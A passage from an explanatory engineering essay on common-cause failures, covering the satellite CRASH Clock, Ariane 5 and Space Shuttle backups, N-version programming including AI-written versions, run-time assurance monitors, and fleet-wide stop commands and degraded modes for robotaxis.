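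The most crowded region, around that altitude, is about 30 kilometres thick and has a volume of about 18 billion cubic kilometres. With an average of 2 × 10⁻⁷ satellites per cubic kilometre, it holds roughly 3,600 of them. Thiele and colleagues use a collision area of 300 square metres, or 0.0003 square kilometres, so the rate is

½ × (2 × 10⁻⁷)² × 0.0003 × 10 × (1.8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per second.

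That is about 0.09 a day, or one possible collision every 11 days. Any one satellite in this region would be involved in one about every 53 years on average. The interval for the region is much shorter because it contains about 6.5 million pairs of satellites, and any of them could be the first to collide. Doubling the number of satellites would cut the time between possible collisions to a quarter.

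### From months to days

If the clock stands at τ days, the chance of at least one possible collision within t days is

1 − exp(−t / τ).

A clock of 5.5 days therefore means a 17 percent chance of a collision in the first 24 hours and a 50 percent chance within 3.8 days. The table applies the formula to Lawler's figure for May 2026 and to values from the *CRASH Clock* page of the Outer Space Institute, a Canadian institute to which two members of the team belong.

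| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6 percent |
| January 2021 | 62 days | 1.6 percent |
| January 2022 | 26 days | 3.8 percent |
| January 2023 | 11 days | 9 percent |
| January 2024 | 6.8 days | 14 percent |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17 percent |
| March 2026 | 3.0 days | 28 percent |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33 percent |

These percentages apply to low orbit as a whole. Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* gave the 17 percent as the average satellite's risk, which is far too high. In the worked example, one satellite's risk is about 1 in 19,000 a day.

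The institute's "danger zone" begins where the chance of a collision within 24 hours passes 50 percent, or a CRASH Clock value of 1.4 days. Thiele and colleagues have called that boundary arbitrary.

The rate of possible collisions more than doubled between June 2025 and May 2026, partly because there were more satellites. Starlink grew from roughly 8,000 satellites to more than 10,000, which would raise the rate by a little over half if they were spread over the same altitudes. Tighter packing may account for much of the rest. SpaceX's move of thousands of satellites to lower orbits in 2026 could also shorten the clock if they end up in a thinner layer, but nobody has published a breakdown that would show whether it has.

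### Why the first figure was too short

Many press reports quote a clock of 2.8 days, which comes from the first version of the paper, posted in December 2025. Gizmodo reported that figure along with 121 days for 2018. Live Science's *Orbiting satellites could start crashing into one another* gave 128 days for 2018, and a 30 percent chance of a collision within 24 hours. Aaron Boley, a co-author of the paper, told Live Science that the team now thought the clock was slightly longer than it had first estimated. The revised value for June 2025 was nearly twice as long.

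The institute says only that the team revised the paper after feedback from the community. The collision areas and the June 2025 catalogue stayed the same, so the most likely change is the factor of one half in the formula. Without it, the calculation counts every pair of satellites twice, though it counts pairs of different kinds, such as a satellite and a piece of debris, only once.

The published numbers fit that explanation. In 2025 most of the risk came from satellites meeting other satellites, so the correction would almost double the clock, and the clock rose by 96 percent. In 2018 mixed pairs accounted for more of the risk, and the clock rose by only 36 percent. The revised paper still gives a rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ per second for the 550-kilometre region, which is twice what its daily figure implies and appears to be left over from the first version.

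The correction weakens the headline figure, but the clock still fell by a factor of 30, rather than 43, in seven and a half years. FOD News' *New Peer-Reviewed Study Puts CRASH Clock LEO Collision Risk at 2.5 Days* reports that the journal *Acta Astronautica* has since published the study.

### What counts as a collision

The clock counts any pass within 10 metres between two satellites, two rocket bodies or one of each. For a pass between a satellite or rocket body and a piece of debris, the limit is 5 metres. Thiele and colleagues acknowledge that many of these passes would be misses.

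The CRASH Clock uses a collision distance of 10 metres because satellites can be long and thin. A Starlink V2 mini is about 29 metres across with its solar panels extended, but only 4.1 metres wide and 0.3 metres thick. If two such satellites tumble out of control, their orientation determines whether they touch. For two thin rods at random angles, the typical collision distance is about 0.3 times their length, or 8.7 metres for a V2 mini. If every satellite were as long as a V2 mini, the clock for June 2025 would be about seven days.

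The 5.5-day clock is based on a distance of 10 metres, but most types of satellite are smaller. Using average sizes from ESA's environment report, Thiele and colleagues also calculate a clock based on 4.8 metres, which gives 23 days. The chance of a collision within 24 hours then drops from 17 percent to about 4 percent. This lower figure is a better guide when satellites can't dodge but can still control their orientation, as they might in safe mode. The 10-metre clock suits a worse failure, in which they tumble.

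Thiele and colleagues reply that the trend matters more than the exact value and looks the same whichever distance is used. They are mostly right, because a smaller distance lengthens the clock by a similar factor at every date. But a fixed distance ignores changes in satellite size. If the average satellite has grown since 2018, the danger has risen faster than the clock shows.

The clock also leaves out objects too small to track. Lawler estimates that there are more than one million potentially lethal untracked pieces, and calculates that one the size of a hockey puck would hit with the energy of two kilograms of TNT. The Outer Space Institute called the clock conservative for this reason in an earlier version of its page, but has since dropped that claim and now refers to a "potential collision". This wording is fairer because the clock also counts near misses, which shortens its estimate.

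### Orbits are not random

A gas model describes a constellation only roughly, because the satellites' timing keeps those on crossing orbits apart. Scientific American describes an ideal constellation in which concentric shells of evenly spaced satellites interweave without colliding. It could be very dense and still have few close passes, as long as every satellite keeps its place.

Satellites would stay in their orderly arrangement only briefly after control failed, but the clock may still overstate the danger in the first hours. If the average altitudes of two satellites differ by 100 metres, the lower one gains about 14 kilometres a day on the other. Drag also affects satellites unequally once they turn to different angles, so they soon stop reaching the points where their orbits cross at the planned times.

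The model's use of average density can also understate the risk of collision in some places. Satellites on tilted orbits bunch together near the northernmost and southernmost points of their paths, so encounters are more frequent there than the average implies.

To test the model, Thiele and colleagues simulated the movement of every catalogued object and recorded passes within 1 kilometre and 100 metres. The objects move so fast that the simulations needed time steps of 0.05 seconds to track the 1-kilometre passes and 0.001 seconds to track the 100-metre passes. Lawler reports that the simulations agreed with the formula, and that the first collision might happen within hours of losing control or might take weeks.

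That is good evidence that the formula gets the overall rate of close passes about right, but weaker evidence for the first few hours. The simulation starts from public catalogue orbits, which can be wrong by a kilometre or more, so it may not reproduce the spacing that operators maintain. It also leaves out drag, so it can't show how quickly a real shell would become disordered.

The later paper *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (2026) uses a modified clock based on the objects' geometric areas. It cites the original clock's value for context but does not try to match it, because the two clocks make different assumptions about encounters. It also lets the collision rate change over time, which is more realistic than a constant rate once satellites have begun to fail and drift.

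### One collision and a runaway

The CRASH Clock measures only the time until the first possible collision, though some coverage treats it as a countdown to Kessler syndrome, a runaway growth of debris that NASA researcher Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais described in 1978. The runaway begins when the fragments from one collision cause, on average, more than one further collision before drag removes them. Sarah Thiele told IEEE Spectrum that "it's not that we're days away from Kessler syndrome", according to TechSpot's *The "Crash Clock" shows how close we are*.

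The two also run on very different timescales. Thiele and colleagues write that the first phase of a runaway, which some researchers think has already begun, takes decades to centuries to develop. Hyman's *Our increasingly cluttered skies* quotes Hugh Lewis, who likewise expects "a steady increase in risks and collisions" instead of a sudden change within the present generation.

Altitude affects how long debris stays in orbit. Universe Today's *Solving the Space Junk Crisis Isn't Just About Counting Trash* describes a study by Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. At 500 to 600 kilometres, the thin air brings debris down within a few years. At around 850 kilometres, old rocket stages can stay up for decades or centuries, and Turyshev finds that debris there would keep multiplying even if all launches stopped.

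Lawler cites an analysis by Lewis and Kessler which found that the dense region near 550 kilometres, where Starlink operates, is the only one below 800 kilometres that already exceeds the runaway threshold. It holds so many satellites that fragments could do a lot of damage before they fall. The region would probably recover much sooner than higher orbits if operators stopped refilling it, because a runaway needs new targets as well as fragments.

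A single collision would still make others harder to avoid in the following weeks. The 2009 collision produced at least 2,000 pieces of debris. Lawler says it typically takes about 100 days to catalogue half the debris from such an event, and satellites can't dodge pieces that haven't been catalogued. Without control, they couldn't avoid the catalogued pieces either.

### What two solar storms did

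The extra drag during a solar storm makes satellites' future positions harder to predict. Thiele has called a large storm the most likely cause of the scenario the clock describes, according to Live Science. Two recent storms show different parts of that danger.

In February 2022, a fairly weak geomagnetic storm struck a day after SpaceX launched 49 Starlink satellites into an initial orbit that dipped to about 210 kilometres. SpaceX said drag was up to 50 percent higher than on earlier launches. It put the satellites into safe mode and turned them edge-on to the air to reduce drag, but most could not leave safe mode to climb to a higher orbit. The company expected to lose up to 40 of them.

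This was a common-cause failure, since one event hit a whole batch of satellites while their low starting altitude made them vulnerable. It is poor evidence for the clock's scenario, though, because the low altitude also meant that they soon fell and burned up in the atmosphere instead of drifting through crowded orbits. Satellites at 550 kilometres face much thinner air and have far more time to respond.

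The storm of May 2024 was the strongest in about two decades, and it affected satellites at their working altitudes. TechSpot reports that the predicted positions of some satellites shifted by kilometres within hours. Many satellites automatically fired their thrusters to counter the drag. In a 2024 analysis that Thiele and colleagues cite, William Parker and Richard Linares of MIT found that nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred at about the same time. Each manoeuvre made older predictions of that satellite's path less useful to everyone else.

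Lawler called such periods "terrifying". Poor predictions can also lead an operator to underestimate the risk, because the calculated probability of a collision may never reach the usual threshold for a manoeuvre, as with badly tracked debris.

Even so, no known collision followed. The clock was at about 6.8 days in 2024, so if avoidance had failed completely for two days, the chance of a possible collision would have been about 25 percent, or 7 percent counting only passes within 4.8 metres. Because a collision was unlikely even in that case, the lack of one is weak evidence of how well avoidance worked.

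The satellites also kept their power, communications and thrusters in May 2024. Their operators lacked good forecasts for a few days, which is only half of the clock's premise. The storm of 1859, the usual benchmark for an extreme event, was by many estimates about twice as strong, and no large constellation has faced one like it. A storm could therefore still cause a total loss of control, although neither recent storm came close to doing so.

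### When only one fleet fails

Lawler also lists a bad software update and a cyberattack as possible triggers. Either would be more likely to disable one operator's fleet than every satellite in low orbit, because competing operators generally don't run the same software. If tracking still works, satellites from other fleets can dodge the disabled ones, so the main danger is a collision between two satellites that can't maneuver.

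The region around 550 kilometres in altitude, where Starlink dominates, accounted for about half of the total collision rate in June 2025. If a fault had disabled only Starlink, the CRASH Clock would therefore have been roughly 11 days or less, even if every other operator had avoided Starlink's satellites perfectly.

A fault in part of the fleet would be much less dangerous than one that disabled every satellite. If a faulty update disabled a random tenth of the satellites, neither satellite could move in only a hundredth of the pairs, which strengthens the case for staged updates.

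The length of a failure matters as much as its reach. Starlink's worldwide outage in July 2025 lasted two and a half hours for most customers. At the May 2026 value of the clock, a total loss of control for that long would carry a 4 percent chance of a possible collision. A six-day loss, as long as Galileo's 2019 outage, would raise the chance to 91 percent, or about 44 percent using the 4.8-metre distance. An operator that can restore control within hours would probably come through even a complete failure safely, but one that needs a week to diagnose the fault probably would not.

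## Independent backups and overrides

An operator regains control of a fleet faster if its backup survives the original fault. In Galileo's short outage of November 2018, eight months before its six-day outage, the backup timing facility made the same error as the primary one. Some of the best-documented attempts to avoid this problem were made on rockets and spacecraft.

### Ariane 5's identical guidance units

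On 4 June 1996, on its first flight, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement, which had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch to it at once.

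The software in both units converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. The number depended on horizontal speed. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, the rocket engineers had written the software for, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same one data cycle later, within 72 milliseconds. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message from the failed active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

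For this fault, the β of the beta-factor model was 1, and a third identical unit would have failed too. The shutdown rule made matters worse by switching off two healthy units. The specification required a unit to stop its processor after any software error, which is reasonable if the cause is a random hardware fault and the other unit is healthy. The board thought both units could have gone on supplying their best estimates instead.

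The failed calculation was needed only to align the units before lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload and because they believed the other three could not get too large. Nobody tested the units on Ariane 5's trajectory, and the full flight simulations replaced them with other software. The board concluded that a realistic ground test would have exposed the fault.

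### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

NASA's Space Shuttle had four main computers running identical software in step. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, the original design had no further backup. NASA reconsidered this because one software error could affect all four computers, and because synchronising them tightly made the system complex.

The Space Shuttle added a fifth computer running different software written by a different company, as Johnson describes in *Space Shuttle General Purpose Computer (GPC) Case Study*. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the backup program was deliberately limited to what the Shuttle needed to complete its ascent or return safely, keep control in orbit and manage essential systems. It was small enough to fit into one computer's memory all at once,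 and a small program also gives programmers fewer places to make a mistake.

The fifth computer could protect against a coding error in the main software, which four identical computers could not. But NASA had to pay for and maintain a second program and make the two work together. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned first launch, the crew and technicians tried to start the backup and failed, which delayed the launch. Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, writes that the backup could not have started properly alongside the main software.

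The backup wasn't completely separate from the main computers either. It used data from them to keep track of the Shuttle's state, so bad data could in principle have caused errors in the backup too. Without that link, the backup would have been more independent but less ready to take over in mid-flight.

By 1996 no crew had had to use the backup in flight, according to the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). This is little evidence either way about its value, because NASA built it for a very rare event.

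### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Separately written software helps only if the programmers make different mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming hoped they would. In this method, several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the programs run together, and the system uses the majority's answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, the majority fails on only about three in a million.

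*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a 1984 experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

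Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates would occur if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since all the ones Knight and Leveson analysed occurred at both. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

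Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, an improvement of about 18 times. If the programs had failed at the same individual rates but without correlation, the improvement would have been about 640 times.

### The dispute over the experiment

That reply addressed criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They blamed the result on "classroom programmers", a casual development process and too little testing. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

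Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, later analysed 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent.

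Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument on whether program versions fail independently. They never claimed that N-version programming was useless. Neither side had data on whether a stricter process would reduce the overlap in failures, so that question was still open.

Mark Joseph, another of the critics, argued that a voting system produces a wrong result only if its programs make similar errors at the same time. If they disagree, the system can detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard any program could become perfectly reliable by aborting every time. Joseph's objection has more merit than they allowed, but only where the system can safely stop. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red when they disagreed, which works for trains that can wait. A single robotaxi can often wait too. But if unusual weather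 makes two driving programs disagree in several hundred cars at once, stopping them all is itself a fleet-wide failure.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that testing can't justify assuming that two programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. Nobody can run two programs for long enough to check that they fail together less than once in a billion hours.

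### Separately built AI models

AI tools have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, which has revived the idea. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with programs that AI agents wrote in three programming languages, using 23 models from several companies. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

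Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. About 68 percent of the possible groups of three had no failures, while the rest averaged about 416, close to the worst group's 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but had almost no effect on the one mistake that many programs shared.

AI models also share mistakes when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

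*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some questions may have leaked into the models' training data, but removing the suspect ones hardly changed the result.

None of these studies tested driving software, so their percentages don't carry over to cars. But their results do make it risky to assume that a learned monitor will catch a learned driving program's mistakes. Suppose a driving program makes a dangerous mistake in one situation in 10,000, and a monitor misses 1 percent of dangerous mistakes in general tests. If their failures were independent, a dangerous mistake would go uncaught in one situation in a million. But if the monitor learned from similar data and misses half of this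 particular program's mistakes, that happens in one situation in 20,000, or 50 times as often. The relevant test is therefore how the monitor performs in situations where that program has already failed.

A shared blind spot can also distort the safety evidence. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes. A company that used a learned monitor to count its driving software's errors could undercount them for the same reason.

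### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, the backup has a much easier job than the primary controller. The complex primary controller operates the vehicle, a monitor checks its next actions, and a simple backup takes over while it can still keep the vehicle safe. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case in which the primary controller was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. An automatic system, which the Air Force had introduced less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

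The monitor doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can verify the monitor, the backup and the switch without repeating that work each time the primary software changes. This would be valuable to a robotaxi company that updates its driving software every few weeks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this way of limiting what the learned controller may do because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

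A backup can prevent a collision only if it takes over early enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can save. The safe set therefore contains only states from which the backup can still prevent a collision. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives a switching rule in which the monitor predicts the state the vehicle would be in one time step after the primary controller's command. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup's command replaces it.

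### A braking example

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v. Its backup can brake with deceleration a, and the brakes take effect after a delay τ. The car is in the safe set if its distance d from the obstacle satisfies

d ≥ vτ + v² / (2a).

At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), the car travels 4.5 metres during the 0.3-second delay before the brakes take effect. It then travels 18.75 metres while slowing at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 23.25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car moves 1.5 metres between checks, so the backup must brake if the obstacle is less than 24.75 metres away at any check. A car that is still speeding up needs slightly more distance. If the backup waits until the obstacle is 20 metres away, the car hits it at about 22 kilometres per hour.

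The same formula gives a speed limit. If the sensors reliably detect obstacles up to 50 metres away, the car can stop in time from at most

a × (√(τ² + 2d/a) − τ),

or about 82 kilometres per hour.

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are correct. On a slippery road that allows a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 42 metres to stop. A backup that assumes 6 metres per second squared would start braking about 23 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at 38 kilometres per hour. In a storm, every backup in the fleet could make the same wrong assumption on the same evening, even though each is independent of the driving software.

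### What a simple monitor can't judge

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design in which a conventional laser-based detector checks a car's learned perception software. The detector is mathematically guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If the learned software misses such an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car.

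The detector can sense an object but not identify it, so it could not have recognised a school bus. It can respond only by stopping the car completely. If hundreds of cars carry the same overcautious monitor, one snowstorm could stop them all even when the driving software has no fault.

Bansal and colleagues reduce needless stops by having the safety layer send the violated constraint back to the learned software and request a new plan. The safety layer overrides the software only if the new plan is also unsafe. They also let the safety layer use learned lane detection, which safety standards normally forbid. The researchers consider lane detection separate from obstacle detection if neither function feeds into the other. But that definition still lets both use the same camera, so low sun could make both fail at once.

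A monitor can also check instructions that come from outside the car. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a framework that checks high-level commands before the vehicle carries them out. It tests whether the vehicle could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. If that budget were battery charge, a similar check might have kept some of Waymo's cars out of the July 2026 fireworks crowd.

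### Who could override a whole fleet

An on-board monitor covers the next few seconds of one car's journey and has no information about how many other cars are stopping, so someone else has to handle problems that affect the whole fleet.

A human control room is the most flexible option because its staff can recognise a blackout or a parade, choose between parking cars and withdrawing them, and reverse a bad decision. But it is a poor independent override if it uses the same network and staff as everyday operations. In San Francisco, the surge that delayed Waymo's remote assistance also delayed its emergency hotline. A separate duty officer with a separate connection would have been more useful than more agents in the same queue. That officer would also need the authority to suspend service without first considering passengers' trips, since Waymo acted late partly because it wanted to complete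 them.

Police, firefighters or a regulator could have their own command. Responders often know about a danger before the company does, and they shouldn't have to spend 53 minutes on hold to report it. California's two-minute limit for leaving an emergency zone depends on such messages getting through. For a single car, the most dependable control is probably one on the vehicle, such as a switch that lets a firefighter put it in neutral and push it. The switch needs no network, and only someone standing next to the car can misuse it.

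"Stop" is often the wrong command, though. In San Francisco and Wuhan the cars had already stopped, and the responders needed them to move. Responders should at least have separate commands for stopping immediately, pulling over and leaving the area.

The third option is an on-board limit that no remote command can override. A car might reject any instruction that would take it out of the safe set in the braking example, or any instruction to stop in a fast lane while it could still reach a shoulder. This would protect against mistakes in the control room as well as intruders, provided that over-the-air updates can't rewrite the limit. But correcting a mistake in the limit would then require a visit to every car. Ariane 5's shutdown rule was a fixed limit of this kind, identical in both units and wrong for the situation that arose. Such limits should therefore be few, and simple enough to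 test exhaustively.

### When the stop command is the shared cause

A company that discovers a dangerous defect in all its cars needs some way to take them off the road. But a command that can stop every car could also stop them all needlessly if an operator selects the wrong city, a sensor raises a false alarm, or somebody steals the password. Making the command more effective in a real emergency also increases the damage it does in a false one.

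One safeguard is to divide the city into zones, each with its own credentials, and limit each command to one zone. The cars should check that a command is valid for their zone, because a central server doing the checks could approve a command for every zone at once. In a citywide emergency, the company would then have to send a separate command to each zone, which is slow but may be acceptable if it can start with the most dangerous zones.

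Another safeguard is to require two people, preferably from different organisations, to approve a stop. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance a year of wrongly approving one. If their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly approve a stop about once in 10,000 years. If 10 percent of their mistakes had a common cause, such as the same false alarm on both screens, this would happen about once in 900 years. Requiring two approvals can also block a necessary stop. If each person is unreachable 5 percent of the time, a necessary stop fails almost 10 percent of the time. Requiring any two out of three people reduces that to 0.7 percent and only slightly raises the risk of a wrongly approved stop.

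The delay need not add much risk. Waymo's school-bus defect led to 12 known citations in about seven weeks, or one every four days, so a ten-minute wait for a second approval would have carried about a 1 in 600 chance of another citation. An intruder who makes cars drive dangerously leaves much less time, but the on-board limit is meant for that case and can act without waiting for approval.

A third safeguard is to make stop commands expire, perhaps after 15 minutes, unless somebody renews them. A false command would then end by itself, and an intruder would need continued access to keep the cars stopped. When a command expires, each car should check its surroundings before moving, because the original hazard, such as a fire, may still be there and a network failure may have prevented anyone from renewing the command.

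For a fleet in traffic, sending a stop command when needed seems safer than letting cars drive only while they keep receiving permission, at least if each car has a sound on-board backup. Some designers might prefer continuous permission because an intruder could not then keep a dangerous fleet moving by blocking the stop signal. But every network failure would cause a mass stoppage, which is probably close to what happened in Wuhan.

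A company has to rehearse whichever arrangement it chooses. The Shuttle's backup failed to start on the day of the first planned launch, when it had to work with the real primary system. A company can test a stop command in one zone at four in the morning, count the cars that stop, and time how long they take to start moving again.

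## Fail-operational design and graceful degradation

The driver of an ordinary car can usually still steer by hand if the power steering fails, and can brake without electronics by pushing hard on the pedal. A robotaxi has no driver to do either. The robotaxi built by Zoox, which Amazon owns, has no steering wheel or pedals (Axios, *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026). Remote staff can't take over in these failures. Waymo's remote staff only give advice, and even a remote driver needs a working computer, brakes and steering in the car.

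A driverless car needs a second set of parts that can keep it under control after something in the first set fails.

### Two of everything

Waymo (2017) listed backups for steering, braking, power and computing, as well as thousands of self-checks a second. On its page about backup systems, Waymo describes a second computer that always runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the first has failed.

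The newest hardware seems to go further. Waymo (2026) compares its two computers to "two independent engines" that normally run in parallel as one unit, and says that if one develops a fault, the other takes over. The description doesn't make clear whether each computer can do all the work alone. If it can, the car could in principle finish its trip, but if the two normally share the work, the remaining computer has half the computing power and may manage only simpler driving. Fox News writes, in a summary of the company's documents from August 2026, that a serious failure could make the car stop early.

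A second computer doesn't help if it draws power from the battery that failed, so the other parts need backups too. Suppose a control path has four parts (computer, power supply, brakes and steering), each with a small probability p of failing during a trip. If engineers install two complete paths with no connections between them, each path has about a 4p chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is about 16p². If they cross-connect the paths so that either computer can use either power supply and either set of brakes, the car loses control only when both parts of the same kind fail, which has a probability of about 4p². The connections cut the risk from independent failures by three quarters, but a short circuit or bad data can spread through them. Both estimates also assume that identical parts fail independently of each other.

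Zoox calls its design fail-operational. EVmagz reports that the car has two batteries, and that if one of them or a power converter stops working, the car can pull over, switch on its hazard lights and open its doors. Under Stolte and colleagues' stricter definition, this would be fail-degraded, because the trip ends early. According to CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), Zoox follows the ISO 26262 process to set safety requirements for its sensors, computers and actuator controllers. That standard applies to one vehicle at a time, which suits failures of a car's own components.

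Opening the doors is sensible at a quiet kerb but less so beside fast traffic. Waymo advises passengers to stay inside with their seat belts on after an unexpected stop unless they have an urgent reason to leave. Ideally, the car would either open its doors or advise passengers to stay inside, depending on where it has stopped.

### Thirty seconds of control

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour (16.7 metres per second) when its main computer fails, and the nearest safe stopping place is 500 metres ahead. At a steady speed, the car gets there in 30 seconds, plus about four more for gentle braking at the end. If it first slows to 30 kilometres per hour, it needs about a minute. Slowing down makes each metre safer but requires the backup to work for longer.

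If the backup computer fails once in 10,000 hours on average, the chance that it fails during those 34 seconds is about one in a million. It is much more likely to have failed earlier without anyone noticing. If the car tests the backup only once every ten hours of driving, the chance that it is already broken when needed averages about one in 2,000. This is a good reason to check the backup continuously or, as in Waymo's newer design, to use it all the time.

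The manoeuvre takes less energy than the wait for a recovery crew. A car that needs three kilowatts for its computer, sensors, steering and brakes uses about 28 watt-hours in 34 seconds. Hazard lights, doors and communications that draw 300 watts use 100 watt-hours in a 20-minute wait. In the earlier example of 100 stopped cars and ten crews, the last car waits three hours and 20 minutes and uses one kilowatt-hour, so a backup battery sized for a single breakdown could run out during a mass stoppage.

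### A ladder of degraded states

After a fault, the car should lose as little function as the remaining parts allow. The ladder below is an example, and a real design would have more steps.

| State | Example of a fault that triggers it | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Slower driving to the end of the trip | One of several overlapping sensors fails | Both control paths |
| Leaving the fast road at the next exit | A backup computer or brake channel fails | One complete control path |
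| Stopping on the shoulder | The main computer or a power supply fails, and the backup can drive only for a short time | Steering, brakes and a view of the next lane |
| Stopping in lane | The car can't steer reliably or can't see beside it | Brakes |

In the second state, the car still drives normally, but another fault could leave it with no fallback. It should therefore get off the motorway while it can. Whether it may then finish the trip on slower streets depends on how likely a second fault is judged to be.

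The right speed depends on what has failed. A car at 60 kilometres per hour that slows at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 23 metres, by the earlier braking formula without the delay. If a fault halves the available deceleration, the car has to slow to about 42 kilometres per hour to stop in the same distance.

The ladder works only if the car can detect which of its parts are still reliable. A car that can't confirm its side-facing sensors work may be safer stopping in lane than changing lanes. Losing the connection to the company affects none of the parts in the table, so it shouldn't by itself put the car in the last state, as it may have done in Wuhan. Stopping between two states can be worse than either. Understanding AI describes a Waymo car that had stopped "partially between two lanes" when a car behind tried to get round it and scraped its side.

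### Releasing updates in stages

Backups in each car help little if a bad update reaches every car. In a staged release, the company sends new software to a small group of cars, watches them and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If the first 30 cars in a fleet of 3,000 get an update that stops every car that installs it, the company learns of the defect at once and the other 2,970 cars keep running.

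Staging takes longer to find rare defects because the early stages include fewer cars. If a defect appears on average once in 500 days of driving by one car, the company needs about 1,500 car-days for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. That takes 50 days with 30 cars and five days with 300. A defect that appears only during a blackout will probably pass every stage undetected, because a blackout is unlikely to happen during the staged release.

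The first cars to get an update should come from all over the city. Thirty cars from one depot would test it only on that area's streets, and they would block those streets together if it failed. A company could also keep a fifth of its fleet one release behind at all times, so that a new defect could never reach every car. Those cars would also get fixes late, so urgent security patches would need an exception.

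Good operational evidence supports staging updates. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world at once, crashing about 8.5 million of them. It then began releasing such updates in stages. In 2016, half the GPS constellation still had good data because operators uploaded to one satellite after another. Waymo also spread its August 2025 release over several weeks, but the school-bus defect still reached the whole fleet.

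Even with a staged release, software still needs checks before the first car gets it. Waymo slides (Victor, 2021) show a safety determination before each new release, and Axios reports that Zoox's published framework covers how the company decides whether to release an update.

### Splitting the servers into cells

A company can divide its central services in a similar way. In a cell design, each group of cars has its own dispatch, map and login servers, and its cars don't switch to another group's servers if their own fail. An ordinary backup data centre takes over the load when the first one fails, but if a malformed request or a surge in traffic caused the failure, the same traffic can bring down the backup too. Keeping the cells separate would limit such a fault to one cell, or 100 cars in a fleet of 1,000 divided evenly into ten cells.

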